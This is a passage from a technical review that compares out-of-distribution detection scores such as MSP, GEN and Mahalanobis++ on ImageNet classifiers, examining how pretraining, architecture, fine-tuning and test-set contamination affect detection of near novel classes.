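Their analysis assumes that the features have passed through a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. This is true of ResNets, but the last features of ViT and Swin come from a normalisation layer and can be negative. Positive and negative values then partly cancel in the sum, so r no longer measures how large a share the top features have. For example, features of (−4, −1, 2, 4) give r = 1/6, and changing the −4 to −6 makes r negative, although the two largest features stay the same.

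This probably explains much of ASH's drop in performance. Across the seven networks that Shin and Kim tested, ASH had a near AUROC of 72% to 80% on the three ResNets and 46% to 62% on the other four. One of those four is ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network that also normalises its last features, so the attention mechanism of transformers can't be the only cause. Part of the poor result on the ViT comes from the energy score, which reached only 62.4% without ASH. On Swin-T, energy alone reached 73.2% and ASH 46.5%, so the shaping caused most of the poor result there.

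ReAct, which caps large feature values and leaves small ones unchanged, does not collapse in this way. On the ViT, it was 7 points better than plain energy but 4 points worse than MSP.

### Is MSP hard to beat on near classes?

Of the 17 alternatives to MSP that Shin and Kim tested, only GEN and relative Mahalanobis beat it on near classes with all three main classifiers. The next table adds their four other networks. The last column gives the best of the 18 scores for each network.

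| Network | MSP | GEN | Relative Mahalanobis | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 72.4 | 70.2 | 71.8 | 73.1 (KL-Matching) |
| ResNet-50 | 76.0 | 76.9 | 76.7 | 78.2 (ASH) |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 78.1 | 79.1 | 77.7 | 80.7 (NNGuide) |
| ConvNeXt-B | 78.3 | 83.0 | 80.9 | 83.0 (GEN) |
| MaxViT-T | 75.9 | 79.4 | 80.1 | 81.0 (Mahalanobis++) |
| Swin-T | 76.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 | 79.7 (Relative Mahalanobis++) |
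| ViT-B/16 | 73.5 | 76.3 | 80.0 | 80.1 (Relative Mahalanobis++) |

KL-Matching compares an image's class probabilities with the typical probabilities for each class, and NNGuide uses the image's similarity to nearby training images. MaxViT-T combines convolution with attention.

On the ResNets, even the best score, picked after seeing the results, beat MSP by only 0.7 to 2.7 points. On the other four networks, the best score beat MSP by 3 to 6.6 points. The gap was largest on the ViT, partly because MSP did worse there than on most of the other networks. The best score on the ViT was only two points better than the best on ResNet-50.

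No score beat MSP on all seven networks. GEN beat it on every network except ResNet-18, and the ResNet-18 result looks like a mistake. GEN's AUROC and FPR95 there are within about 0.1 points of energy's on all five test sets, although the two scores have quite different formulas and give clearly different results on every other network. On this evidence, GEN is a safer default than MSP for near classes.

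Zhang and colleagues found even smaller gains when they trained a ResNet-18 on 200 ImageNet classes and tested it on the same novel images. MSP had a near AUROC of 83.3%, averaged over three training runs. Temperature scaling was the only post-hoc method that did better, at 83.7%. It divides all the logits by a constant before the softmax, which makes the probabilities more or less extreme without changing the predicted class. ASH was nearly four points better than MSP on far classes but a point worse on near ones. The results varied little between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.06 points for MSP, so even these small differences are probably real for this network.

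Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by one number, also raised the near AUROC of ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet-1K from 76.0% to 77.1%, a gain about half as large as ASH's.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2026) compared scores on smaller sets of training classes. It trained VGG-13, an older convolutional network, from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained ViT, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. For each condition, it used statistical tests to identify a top group of scores that could not be separated from the best one. On near test sets, energy, maximum logit and NNGuide were regularly in the top group for VGG-13, which goes against the idea that simple confidence is enough. For the ViT, the top groups were largest on near test sets, so the choice of score mattered less there.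 MSP and GEN were strongest at a different task, detecting images of the training classes that the classifier had labelled wrongly.

The same analysis conflicts with the ImageNet results on GradNorm, the gradient-based score. GradNorm was consistently in or near the top group for the fine-tuned ViT, but it was the worst of the 18 scores on the ViT that Shin and Kim tested, with a near AUROC of 39.3%. The analysis also used a different measure, based on the errors a system makes at different acceptance rates, and tried versions of GradNorm that first filter the features. Pretraining may matter more than these differences, since GradNorm also did far better on ImageNet-O with a ViT that had extra pretraining than with DeiT, which had none.

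### New classes and new styles

Yang and colleagues tested nine scores on ImageNet-OOD and on OpenImage-O, which comes from a different source than the training data. They wanted to find out how much the scores depend on photographic style instead of on whether a class is new. They also checked whether each score ranks black-and-white sketches of the training classes above photographs of new classes, as a detector of new classes should. The table gives the average AUROC over 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K.

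| Score | ImageNet-1K against OpenImage-O | ImageNet-1K against ImageNet-OOD | Sketches against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 46.4 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 41.0 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 39.9 |
| Maximum cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 38.0 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 31.8 |
| ASH | 90.1 | 79.5 | 41.8 |
| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 | 36.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 30.7 |
| KNN | 76.0 | 59.3 | 26.3 |

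Maximum cosine is the largest cosine between an image's features and the weights of any class.

The advantage of other scores over MSP almost disappears on ImageNet-OOD. ASH was 5.5 points better than MSP on OpenImage-O but 0.3 points worse on ImageNet-OOD. ViM beat MSP by 4.3 points on OpenImage-O and tied with it on ImageNet-OOD. The best score on ImageNet-OOD, maximum cosine, beat MSP by 0.9 points.

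This comparison alone doesn't prove that the scores were reacting to style, because OpenImage-O also contains different classes. Yang and colleagues therefore ran a more direct test with ImageNet-R, which shows training classes as paintings, cartoons and other renditions. They divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each, by distance from the closest ImageNet-1K image. At similar distances, the energy score, ViM and ReAct on a ResNet-50 were better at rejecting the renditions than the new classes. A detector of new classes should do the opposite, because the renditions still belong to the training classes.

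In one example, MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct all scored a photograph of an ostrich higher than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in on the photograph, the classifier still recognised the ostrich with 98% confidence. MSP scored the zoomed photograph higher than 95.3% of the ImageNet-OOD images, but energy scored it higher than 83.7%, and ViM and ReAct higher than only about 61%.

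Some of this sensitivity doesn't come from training. Yang and colleagues also calculated the scores on ResNet-50s with random weights. The AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was close to 50%, as expected for networks that have learned no classes, but the scores still tended to reject heavily blurred photographs and accept noisy ones.

MSP has a milder form of the same problem. Its AUROC of 46.4% in the last column of the table means that a sketch of a training class scores lower than a photograph of a new class slightly more than half the time. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect when they added corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the training classes to the familiar set. MSP's near AUROC on ResNet-50 fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most other methods also lost more than ten points. MSP therefore doesn't reliably detect new classes when the familiar images vary in style.

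Yang and colleagues found that the maximum logit was 0.7 points better than MSP at detecting new classes, but 2.8 points worse at failure detection, where misclassified familiar images should also be rejected. The two scores ranked the ImageNet-OOD images almost identically, but the maximum logit ranked familiar images that the classifier got wrong higher. That counts as an improvement in new-class detection, but it doesn't help someone who wants to avoid wrong answers.

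The finding that MSP is nearly unbeatable applies only under limited conditions. All 13 networks were convolutional, and Shin and Kim found the largest gains over MSP on other kinds of network. Yang and colleagues also left some of the new classes that most resemble the training classes out of ImageNet-OOD. Newer scores may do better. Rozumnyi and colleagues reached 85.6% on ImageNet-OOD with a ResNet-50, although part of the increase may come from their cleaning of the familiar images.

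### How difficult the near classes really are

The averages in the first table say little about how well a detector could do on images that are truly novel. About 41.6% of SSB-hard images contain an object from a training class, according to the check by Bitterwolf and colleagues. Suppose a detector ranks every truly novel image below the familiar ones but can't distinguish these contaminated images from familiar ones. It would get all the pairs right for 58.4% of the images and half the pairs right for the rest:

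0.584 × 100% + 0.416 × 50% = 79.2%

An AUROC of 73% on SSB-hard is therefore much closer to the best realistic result than it seems. A detector can exceed the 79.2%, because an image with a training-class object in the background may still look unusual. GEN on ConvNeXt-B reached 79.4%.

Shin and Kim also give AUROC for SSB-hard and NINCO separately:

| Score | ViT-B/16: SSB-hard | ViT-B/16: NINCO | ResNet-50: SSB-hard | ResNet-50: NINCO |
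|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 68.9 | 78.1 | 72.1 | 80.0 |
| Energy | 58.8 | 66.0 | 72.1 | 79.7 |
| KNN | 65.8 | 82.1 | 59.5 | 77.7 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 72.8 | 87.2 | 71.5 | 82.0 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 72.6 | 87.2 | 66.4 | 83.0 |
| ASH | 53.9 | 52.5 | 72.9 | 83.5 |

On the ViT, relative Mahalanobis beat MSP by 9.1 points on the hand-checked NINCO but by only 3.8 on SSB-hard. On ResNet-50, Mahalanobis++ was 3 points better than MSP on NINCO and 5.7 points worse on SSB-hard, so the average hides a disagreement between the test sets. The contaminated images in SSB-hard may explain part of it, but the two sets also contain different classes, and these results don't show how much each factor contributes.

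Difficulty also depends on how many classes the network has learned. On the same novel test sets, MSP on a ResNet-18 had a near AUROC of 83.3% with 200 training classes and 72.4% with 1,000. With only 200 classes, fewer test images contain a familiar object and fewer training classes resemble the novel ones. The two networks also had different training recipes, which may explain part of the 11-point difference, but that difference is far larger than the best score's 0.7-point gain over MSP on the 1,000-class network.

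Results on one classifier don't carry over reliably to another, even one with the same architecture and training data. Zhang and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each training photograph. Its near AUROC was 77.5% with MSP and 82.2% with ASH, or 1.5 and 4.0 points higher than the standard ResNet-50's. ASH's advantage over MSP therefore grew from 2.2 points to 4.7.

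## Surveys of many ImageNet models: what pretraining adds

On networks trained only on ImageNet-1K, a better score only slightly improves detection of near classes. Pretraining gave much larger gains, but that evidence comes from only a few networks. Two surveys have since applied the same scores to dozens of published ImageNet classifiers, with and without extra pretraining.

### The NINCO survey of 2023

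Bitterwolf and colleagues introduced NINCO, a hand-checked set of 64 novel classes, and tested 26 ImageNet-1K classifiers on it with 11 scores each. Twelve of the classifiers were trained only on ImageNet-1K, nine were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and five had other kinds of pretraining. They calculated FPR95 for each novel class and averaged the 64 results, so a clam class with 31 images counts as much as a salamander class with 176.

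With MSP, FPR95 generally fell as accuracy rose. It was 72.4% for a ResNet-50 with 80.4% accuracy, 65.3% for an EfficientNetV2-M with 85.1% accuracy, and 47.2% for a pretrained ConvNeXt-B with 86.3% accuracy. Pretrained networks tend to be more accurate, but better classification seems to explain only a small part of their advantage. A line fitted to the 12 networks without extra pretraining falls by about 1.1 points of FPR95 for each point of accuracy. The nine networks with ImageNet-21K pretraining are 2.6 points more accurate on average, so the line predicts an FPR95 about 3 points lower. The actual FPR95 was 13 points lower (56.4% against 69.8%).

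Pretraining helped even more with scores that use the features. With the best of the 11 scores for each network, the average FPR95 drops from 69.8% to 59.6% without extra pretraining, and from 56.4% to 40.2% with ImageNet-21K. Choosing the score after seeing the results makes both groups look better than they should, but the pretrained networks gained 16 points and the others only 10. A ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21K had the best result in the survey, an FPR95 of 27.5% with the Mahalanobis score, compared with 51.9% with MSP. The same architecture without pretraining had 60.0% with the Mahalanobis score and 69.5% with MSP.

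The Mahalanobis score was unreliable on other networks. It was 12 points worse than MSP on a pretrained SwinV2 and on a pretrained EfficientNetV2. Only relative Mahalanobis and two versions of the cosine score beat MSP fairly consistently.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also made 17 sets of simple synthetic images, including plain black, white and grey images, stripes and noise. They counted a detector as failing a set if it accepted more than 10% of the images. ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each failed several sets on at least 21 of the 26 networks. A detector that is good at rejecting new classes that resemble the training classes may therefore still accept a black frame from a broken camera.

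### One architecture, several kinds of training

Eight of the classifiers are vision transformers that each have about 87 million parameters and take images 384 pixels wide. They differ mainly in their training, so they are the most useful part of the survey for comparing kinds of pretraining. All figures are percentages, and the last three columns give FPR95 on NINCO.

| Training before ImageNet-1K | Accuracy | MSP | Relative Mahalanobis | Best of 11 scores |
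|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 69.5 | 57.1 | 57.1 |
| None, DeiT3 recipe | 85.1 | 67.3 | 59.4 | 56.9 |
| ImageNet-21K | 86.0 | 51.9 | 31.2 | 27.5 |
| ImageNet-21K, DeiT3 recipe | 86.7 | 61.8 | 48.8 | 47.7 |
| CLIP (OpenAI) | 86.2 | 64.9 | 53.7 | 53.7 |
| CLIP (LAION) | 86.6 | 61.9 | 50.5 | 49.1 |
| CLIP (OpenAI), then ImageNet-12K | 87.0 | 48.8 | 48.4 | 39.1 |
| CLIP (LAION), then ImageNet-12K | 87.2 | 50.2 | 47.3 | 40.1 |

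DeiT3 is a later version of the DeiT training recipe. The two CLIP versions were trained on different collections of captioned images, and ImageNet-12K is ImageNet-21K without its smallest classes.

The six pretrained networks have nearly the same accuracy, between 86.0% and 87.2%, but their best FPR95 ranges from 27.5% to 53.7%. The least accurate of the six detects novel classes best. Someone choosing by accuracy alone could pick a network that accepts about twice as many novel images as the best one.

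More pretraining data did not guarantee better detection either. The CLIP network trained on LAION's roughly two billion captioned images, then fine-tuned directly on ImageNet-1K, did much worse than networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has only about 14 million images. Adding a stage of training on ImageNet-12K lowered the best FPR95 by 9 points for the LAION version and by 15 for the OpenAI version. Labelled images of many classes apparently taught the network something useful that captions had not. This could be finer visual features in general or the novel classes themselves.

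Noisy-student training gave a similar result on a convolutional network, EfficientNet-B7. In this method, one network labels a large collection of images, here Google's JFT-300M dataset, and another learns from those labels. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 86.8%, and FPR95 with MSP fell from 66.8% to 63.2%. But the best FPR95 rose from 53.7% to 55.7%, and the Mahalanobis score got 19 points worse.

CLIP without fine-tuning did even worse. Given only the names of the training classes, a large version had an FPR95 of 67.1% at best and a smaller one 79.1%.

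### Forty-four networks, grouped by pretraining

In 2025, Müller and Hein tested 44 networks with 16 scores on the five ImageNet test sets of OpenOOD. Their own score, Mahalanobis++, scales feature vectors to length one because they then fit the method's Gaussian assumptions better. Its average result over the five sets was better than that of the plain Mahalanobis score on 41 of the 44 networks.

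The next table averages their results by type of pretraining. It leaves out two small EVA02 networks, whose names don't indicate their pretraining data. The last four columns give FPR95 in per cent. The far sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

| Pretraining | Networks | Accuracy | NINCO: MSP | NINCO: Mahalanobis++ | SSB-hard: Mahalanobis++ | Far sets: Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
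| None beyond ImageNet-1K | 18 | 83.3 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 69.6 | 29.7 |
| ImageNet-21K | 20 | 84.8 | 53.6 | 35.6 | 58.5 | 18.3 |
| Pictures with text | 4 | 88.1 | 43.0 | 28.1 | 49.4 | 14.6 |

Networks with extra pretraining did better on every test set, but near classes remained much harder to detect than far ones. The group pretrained on images paired with text had the best averages, which seems to contradict the 2023 survey. But three of the four networks in that group also trained on ImageNet-12K, and three are larger than any of the fine-tuned CLIP networks that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested.

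The groups also contain different architectures. Ten designs appear both with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining, so they allow a fairer comparison: ConvNeXt-B, three sizes of ConvNeXtV2, three of DeiT3, SwinV2-B and two ViTs. Their average FPR95 on NINCO was:

| Pretraining | MSP | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K only | 67.0% | 52.8% |
| ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet-1K | 53.9% | 33.8% |

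Changing only the score lowers FPR95 by 14 points, and changing only the pretraining lowers it by 13. Changing both lowers it by 33, more than the sum of the separate reductions. On ImageNet-O, however, a better score and a pretrained ViT partly corrected the same mistakes. This difference may be partly due to the measure, since the ImageNet-O comparison used AUROC. In the NINCO survey, relative Mahalanobis and pretraining together raised AUROC by slightly more than the sum of their separate gains for the ViT, but by less than the sum for SwinV2 and ConvNeXt-B.

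Pretraining helped less than average in some cases. For the small DeiT3, it improved Mahalanobis++ by less than 3 points and worsened the FPR95 of MSP from 64.3% to 68.7%, although it raised accuracy.

Mahalanobis++ also changes the 2023 conclusion about DeiT3 and CLIP. Replacing the plain Mahalanobis score with Mahalanobis++ lowered the FPR95 on NINCO from 52.5% to 38.8% for the base-size DeiT3 pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and from 57.2% to 35.8% for the base-size CLIP network with ImageNet-12K. For the comparable ViT, it rose from 31.3% to 35.7%. Much of the apparent weakness of DeiT3 and CLIP came from a poor match between the plain score and their features, which did contain evidence of novelty.

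It is less clear whether this also holds for CLIP networks without the ImageNet-12K stage. The closest case among the 44 is a large SigLIP network, which also learned from pictures with text and has no ImageNet-12K training indicated in its name. Its FPR95 on NINCO was 50.3% with MSP and 27.4% with Mahalanobis++. Pretraining on pictures with text can therefore produce good features for this task, at least in a large network with a suitable score.

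### Size, architecture and fine-tuning

Müller and Hein tested several model families in different sizes. The table gives the FPR95 (%) on NINCO with Mahalanobis++. The first column of results is for the "tiny" ConvNeXtV2 and the "small" versions of the other two families. They also tested a "tiny" ViT with ImageNet-21K pretraining, which had an FPR95 of 63.2%.

| Family | Extra pretraining | Tiny or small | Base | Large |
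|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2 | None | 52.3 | 44.7 | 43.0 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | ImageNet-21K | 32.8 | 22.4 | 18.4 |
| DeiT3 | None | 53.5 | 57.2 | 50.4 |
| DeiT3 | ImageNet-21K | 50.8 | 38.8 | 33.9 |
| ViT | ImageNet-21K | 44.6 | 35.7 | 28.9 |

Larger networks usually did better, and size helped more with pretraining than without it, possibly because large networks need more varied data than ImageNet-1K provides to learn additional features. Going from the small to the large DeiT3 lowered FPR95 by 17 points with ImageNet-21K pretraining and by only 3 without it. For ConvNeXtV2, pretraining mattered more than size. The tiny pretrained version beat the large version without pretraining by 10 points, although it was one point less accurate.

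The surveys provide weaker evidence about architecture. Among base-size networks with ImageNet-21K pretraining, the convolutional ConvNeXtV2 had the lowest FPR95, at 22.4%, so good detection doesn't require a transformer. The highest was 65.4% for MLP-Mixer, which had nearly matched a ViT in the CIFAR experiments. However, four versions of ViT-B/16 trained with different recipes ranged from 31.6% to 45.9%. Because the recipe alone can change FPR95 by 14 points, a gap of that size between two published networks can't be attributed to their architectures.

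Two of these ViT versions allow an unusually well-controlled comparison. They started from the same ImageNet-21K weights and differed only in the settings for fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K, such as the learning rate and how training images were altered.

| Fine-tuning recipe | Accuracy | MSP | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugReg | 84.5% | 56.8% | 31.3% | 35.7% |
| AugReg2 | 85.1% | 62.1% | 69.8% | 45.9% |

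The newer recipe gave slightly better accuracy but more than doubled the FPR95 of the Mahalanobis score. Since pretraining, architecture and size were the same, fine-tuning must have caused the difference. Scaling the features recovered much, but not all, of the lost detection performance. A description such as "ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21K" is therefore not enough to predict how well a network will detect near classes.

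Image resolution has a smaller effect. In the NINCO survey, raising the resolution from 224 to 384 pixels lowered the best FPR95 by 4 to 6 points on a pretrained ViT and on DeiT3 with and without pretraining. Published versions of a network that differ in pretraining sometimes also differ in resolution, so some of the gains credited to pretraining may be a few points too high.

Neither survey can isolate the effect of the amount of pretraining data, because the published networks also differ in image source, labels and training method. Isolating it would require networks with the same design and recipe, trained on different numbers of images from the same source.

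### EVA02-L and the other networks of 2026

The lowest error rates come from the tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues. For each network and test set, the table gives the lowest FPR95, in per cent, that any of their 21 scores reached.

| Network | Pretraining | NINCO | SSB-hard | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 59.4 | 73.1 | 64.1 |
| SwinV2-B | ImageNet-21K labels | 32.0 | 47.6 | 36.5 |
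| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21K labels | 26.3 | 46.9 | 35.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21K labels | 24.2 | 49.9 | 33.5 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | Without labels, then ImageNet-21K labels | 17.0 | 41.8 | 25.7 |
| EVA02-L | Without labels, then ImageNet-21K labels | 16.9 | 33.1 | 18.8 |
| DINOv2-g | Without labels, 142 million images | 29.3 | 48.5 | 40.7 |
| DINOv3-7B | Without labels, 1,689 million images | 18.1 | 51.4 | 38.4 |

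EVA02-L had the lowest FPR95 on all three sets, using Mahalanobis++ on NINCO, ViM on SSB-hard and NECO on ImageNet-OOD. NECO measures how much of the feature vector lies along the main directions of the training features. In the 2025 tests, EVA02-L with Mahalanobis++ had an FPR95 of 18.6% on NINCO and about 39% on SSB-hard.

Most of EVA02-L's advantage comes from the network rather than the score. Müller and Hein measured an FPR95 of 29.0% on NINCO for EVA02-L with MSP, while none of their 16 scores brought any network trained only on ImageNet-1K below 42.1%. Switching EVA02-L from MSP to Mahalanobis++ lowered its FPR95 by another 10 points, or about a third.

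A detector that recognised every training-class object in SSB-hard would have an FPR95 of about 40%, so EVA02-L, at 33.1%, must reject many of the images that contain one. EVA02-L's best FPR95 was 24.0% on 208 SSB-hard images that Bitterwolf and colleagues had found free of training classes. If that rate holds for the other images without training classes, EVA02-L accepts a little under half of the images that do contain a training-class object. The sample is small, but it suggests that SSB-hard is harder than NINCO even without those images.

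Rozumnyi and colleagues froze the two DINO networks and trained only a final layer to recognise the ImageNet-1K classes. DINOv3-7B came within 1.2 points of EVA02-L on NINCO, so a good result there requires neither labelled pretraining nor fine-tuning the whole network. However, DINOv3-7B has 6.7 billion parameters, about 22 times as many as EVA02-L. In the earlier CIFAR experiments, which used much smaller networks, pretraining with labels clearly outperformed DINO.

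DINOv3-7B had about six times as many parameters as DINOv2-g and 12 times as many pretraining images. Its FPR95 was 11 points lower (better) on NINCO but 3 points higher (worse) on SSB-hard.

### Had the networks already seen the "novel" classes?

A class counts as novel if it isn't among the classifier's training classes, even if it was in the pretraining data. A ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K may have learned to recognise fur seals before fine-tuning removed "fur seal" from its list of classes, and its features might still separate them from sea lions. In that case, the test would measure what the network retains from pretraining, and would overestimate how well it detects classes absent from both pretraining and fine-tuning.

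If the unexpected images will mostly show common animals and objects, previous exposure to similar images during pretraining is an advantage that an engineer can use. But pretraining may have included nothing similar to a newly designed product or a rare defect.

The test images in ImageNet-O, SSB-hard and ImageNet-OOD all come from ImageNet-21K, so a network pretrained on that dataset has probably trained on many of them, with their correct labels. Hendrycks and colleagues recommended training only on the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes, because ImageNet-O "becomes trivial if models train on ImageNet-22K" (another name for ImageNet-21K).

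The warning makes sense for a network that keeps an output for every ImageNet-21K class, since it could classify the novel object correctly. It is too strong for networks fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, which lose those outputs. The ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues pretrained on ImageNet-21K improved by only a few points on ImageNet-O, and even EVA02-L accepts 18% of the images. We can tell from where the images came from that exposure could have helped, but we can't tell how much.

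The results for DINOv3-7B and EVA02-L fit the objection better. On NINCO, where only one of the 64 classes comes from ImageNet-21K, EVA02-L led DINOv3-7B by 1.2 points. On SSB-hard and ImageNet-OOD, it led by 18 and 20 points. ConvNeXtV2-L, which also trained on ImageNet-21K labels, shows the same pattern with smaller gaps of 10 and 13 points. Training on the test images and their labels would produce this result. Another possible explanation is that the frozen DINO features suit animals better than objects. Most NINCO classes are species, while ImageNet-OOD has no living things. And on ImageNet-O, which also comes from ImageNet-21K, DINOv3-7B did slightly better than the ViT-B/16 pretrained with labels.

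In the ten designs tested both with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining, however, pretraining lowered the average FPR95 of Mahalanobis++ by 19 percentage points on NINCO and by only 11 on SSB-hard. Contamination can explain the difference. If pretraining changed the results only on the 58.4% of SSB-hard images that contain no training-class object, an 11-point drop overall would mean a drop of about 19 points on those images. By this rough calculation, pretraining helped no more on photographs from the pretraining data than on photographs from elsewhere.

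NINCO doesn't remove the problem completely, because pretraining data can include other photographs of the same classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore compared each NINCO class with the 21,843 classes of ImageNet-21K, using the most common predictions of a ViT trained on that dataset. They found no substantial difference in the advantage of pretrained networks between classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K and classes that don't.

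Comparing test classes with and without a counterpart in ImageNet-21K counts against a very large effect of exposure during pretraining, but it can't rule out a moderate one. Bitterwolf and colleagues list only eight of the 64 classes as having no counterpart, and another five as unclear. The eight are chicken quesadillas, cupcakes, fireworks, high heels, waffles, an African thumb piano, a small cactus and a flowering plant. For the pretrained ViT-B/16 with relative Mahalanobis, the average FPR95 was 41% on these eight classes and 30% on the other 56. Exposure could explain this gap, but results for the eight classes range from 1% for the cactus to 88% for high heels, so their average could easily be off by more than 10 points. Bitterwolf and colleagues also found that the two groups gave quite different results on several networks without pretraining, so the groups may differ in difficulty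 for reasons unrelated to exposure.

The matches are also loose. For example, the counterpart of one species of cyanobacterium is "microorganism", from which a network would learn little about that species. A class without a counterpart may still have closely related classes in ImageNet-21K, and a network can learn the relevant features from those.

A detector can miss a new class even when its model saw that class in pretraining, as happened with the Galápagos fur seal. NINCO has 91 photographs of this animal, and ImageNet-1K has the similar class "sea lion". The best detector in the survey, the pretrained ViT-B/16 with the Mahalanobis score, accepted 98% of the photographs as familiar, usually mistaking the animal for a sea lion. MSP accepted all of them, and ViM, the best of the 11 scores on this class, accepted 76%. Yet a ViT that classifies images into the ImageNet-21K classes labelled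 92% of the photographs "fur seal" and 6% "sea lion".

The photographs therefore contain enough information for a network to learn to tell the two animals apart. But Bitterwolf and colleagues do not say whether the ImageNet-21K classifier is the tested ViT before fine-tuning. If it is, fine-tuning either removed the distinction from the features or left it in a form that the scores couldn't use. Otherwise, the tested ViT might never have learned the distinction as well as that classifier did. This single example refutes the claim that pretraining on a class makes detecting it trivial, but such pretraining could still help with many other classes.

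A clean test would control the pretraining data directly. Researchers could choose a set of novel classes and pretrain one network on ImageNet-21K without them, also removing photographs that show them in the background. They would pretrain a second network on the same number of images, with other, randomly chosen classes removed. Both networks would need the same architecture, recipe and fine-tuning, and several training runs each, because fine-tuning alone can change the results so much. The test photographs would have to come from outside ImageNet-21K, and the researchers would have to choose the score in advance.

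If the two networks detected the novel classes equally well, the benefit of pretraining would come from general features. If the network pretrained on those classes did better, the difference would measure the effect of that exposure. A third network could be pretrained without the close relatives as well, such as every other seal when the novel class is a fur seal. Comparing it with the first network would show how much pretraining on similar classes helps. Neither survey included such a test, because both used networks that other people had already trained.

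## Diagnostic experiments on why near classes are missed

A detector can miss a near class because the network's features don't capture how it differs from a familiar class, or because they capture the difference but the score doesn't use it. The fur seals in NINCO could have been missed for either reason. Several studies have looked for the cause by changing one part of a score or one property of the features and measuring the effect on detection.

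### Feature length

Müller and Hein tested the Mahalanobis score's two assumptions, Gaussian features and a shared covariance, to find out why the score fails on some networks that classify very well. With this score, a SwinV2-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K had an FPR95 of 58.2% on NINCO. A ViT-B/16 with the same pretraining data had 31.3%, although it classifies less accurately (84.5% against 87.1%).

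Vectors drawn from a high-dimensional Gaussian have nearly the same length. If 1,024 independent features each had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the length would average 32 and typically vary by only 0.7. Müller and Hein drew artificial vectors from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2-B's classes and compared their lengths with those of the real training features. The real lengths varied much more, both within and between classes. Müller and Hein also subtracted the class means from the real features, compared the values along single directions with a normal curve, and found far more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce. The ViT's features roughly matched a Gaussian in both comparisons.

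One experiment tested the assumption that all classes share the same covariance. It measured the relative difference between each class's variance and the shared variance, then averaged the squared differences over all directions and classes. The average was 0.26 for SwinV2-B, so a class's variance typically differs from the shared variance by about 50%. For the ViT, the average was 0.05, a typical difference of about 22%.

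The proposed remedy, Mahalanobis++, scales all features to length one. The table shows the variance mismatch and the FPR95 on NINCO for six networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

| Network | Mismatch before scaling | Mismatch after scaling | FPR95, Mahalanobis | FPR95, Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, AugReg | 0.05 | 0.05 | 31.3% | 35.7% |
| ViT-B/16, AugReg2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 69.8% | 45.9% |
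| ConvNeXt-B | 0.17 | 0.11 | 48.7% | 28.8% |
| EVA02-B | 0.21 | 0.14 | 31.7% | 23.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 30.3% | 22.4% |
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 | 58.2% | 31.3% |

Scaling nearly halved SwinV2-B's FPR95 and spread the wrongly rejected familiar images over 728 classes instead of 634. Rejecting 5% of the validation images at random would affect about 900 of the 1,000 classes, so wrong rejections are still more common in some classes than in others.

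However, the variance mismatch alone doesn't predict which networks fail. ConvNeXtV2-B has almost as large a mismatch as SwinV2-B but about half the FPR95. After scaling, ConvNeXtV2-B has the largest mismatch of the six networks and the lowest FPR95.

The evidence on feature length is more direct. On SwinV2-B, images with longer features scored as more novel whether or not they were, and novel images with short features scored as familiar. Müller and Hein then multiplied the features of the novel NINCO images by a constant and left the ImageNet features unchanged. When they doubled the NINCO features, the score detected every novel image. When they halved them or multiplied them by zero, it detected none.

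The Mahalanobis score can accept a vector of zeros because the score's scale depends on the training images. Over those images, the average squared Mahalanobis distance to the correct class mean equals the number of features, which is 1,024 for SwinV2-B. A vector of zeros therefore looks ordinary if its squared distance to the nearest class mean is about 1,024 or less. The score accepts some plain synthetic images for the same reason, since they tend to produce short feature vectors. Of 17 sets of such images, the Mahalanobis score failed on 10 with SwinV2-B and 14 with a CLIP network, while Mahalanobis++ failed on none with either network.

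Feature length explains much of the difference between networks, but not why near classes are harder to detect than far ones. On SwinV2-B, scaling lowered the average FPR95 from 69.8% to 46.7% on OpenOOD's near sets and from 22.7% to 13.3% on its far sets, so the gap between near and far remained large. Scaling also discards any information in the length about whether an image belongs to a new class. That may be why it made detection slightly worse on the AugReg ViT, whose feature lengths already needed little correction.

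### Directions within the predicted class

Shin and Kim offer an explanation specific to near classes. Each class has feature directions that its images typically activate. They argue that far images mostly fail to activate those of the class they are assigned to, while near images activate them about as strongly as familiar images do. A score that summarises the whole feature vector then sees nothing unusual. They look for smaller deviations inside those directions, in five steps:

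1. Scale the features to length one and train a sparse autoencoder on the training images. This small network rebuilds each feature vector from a few of 6,144 learned directions, using at most 32 per image.
2. For each class, average how strongly its training images activate each direction, and keep the 16 with the highest averages.
3. Turn these 16 into perpendicular axes, and project the training features of the class onto them. This gives 16 coordinates per image, from which to calculate the class's own mean m and covariance C.
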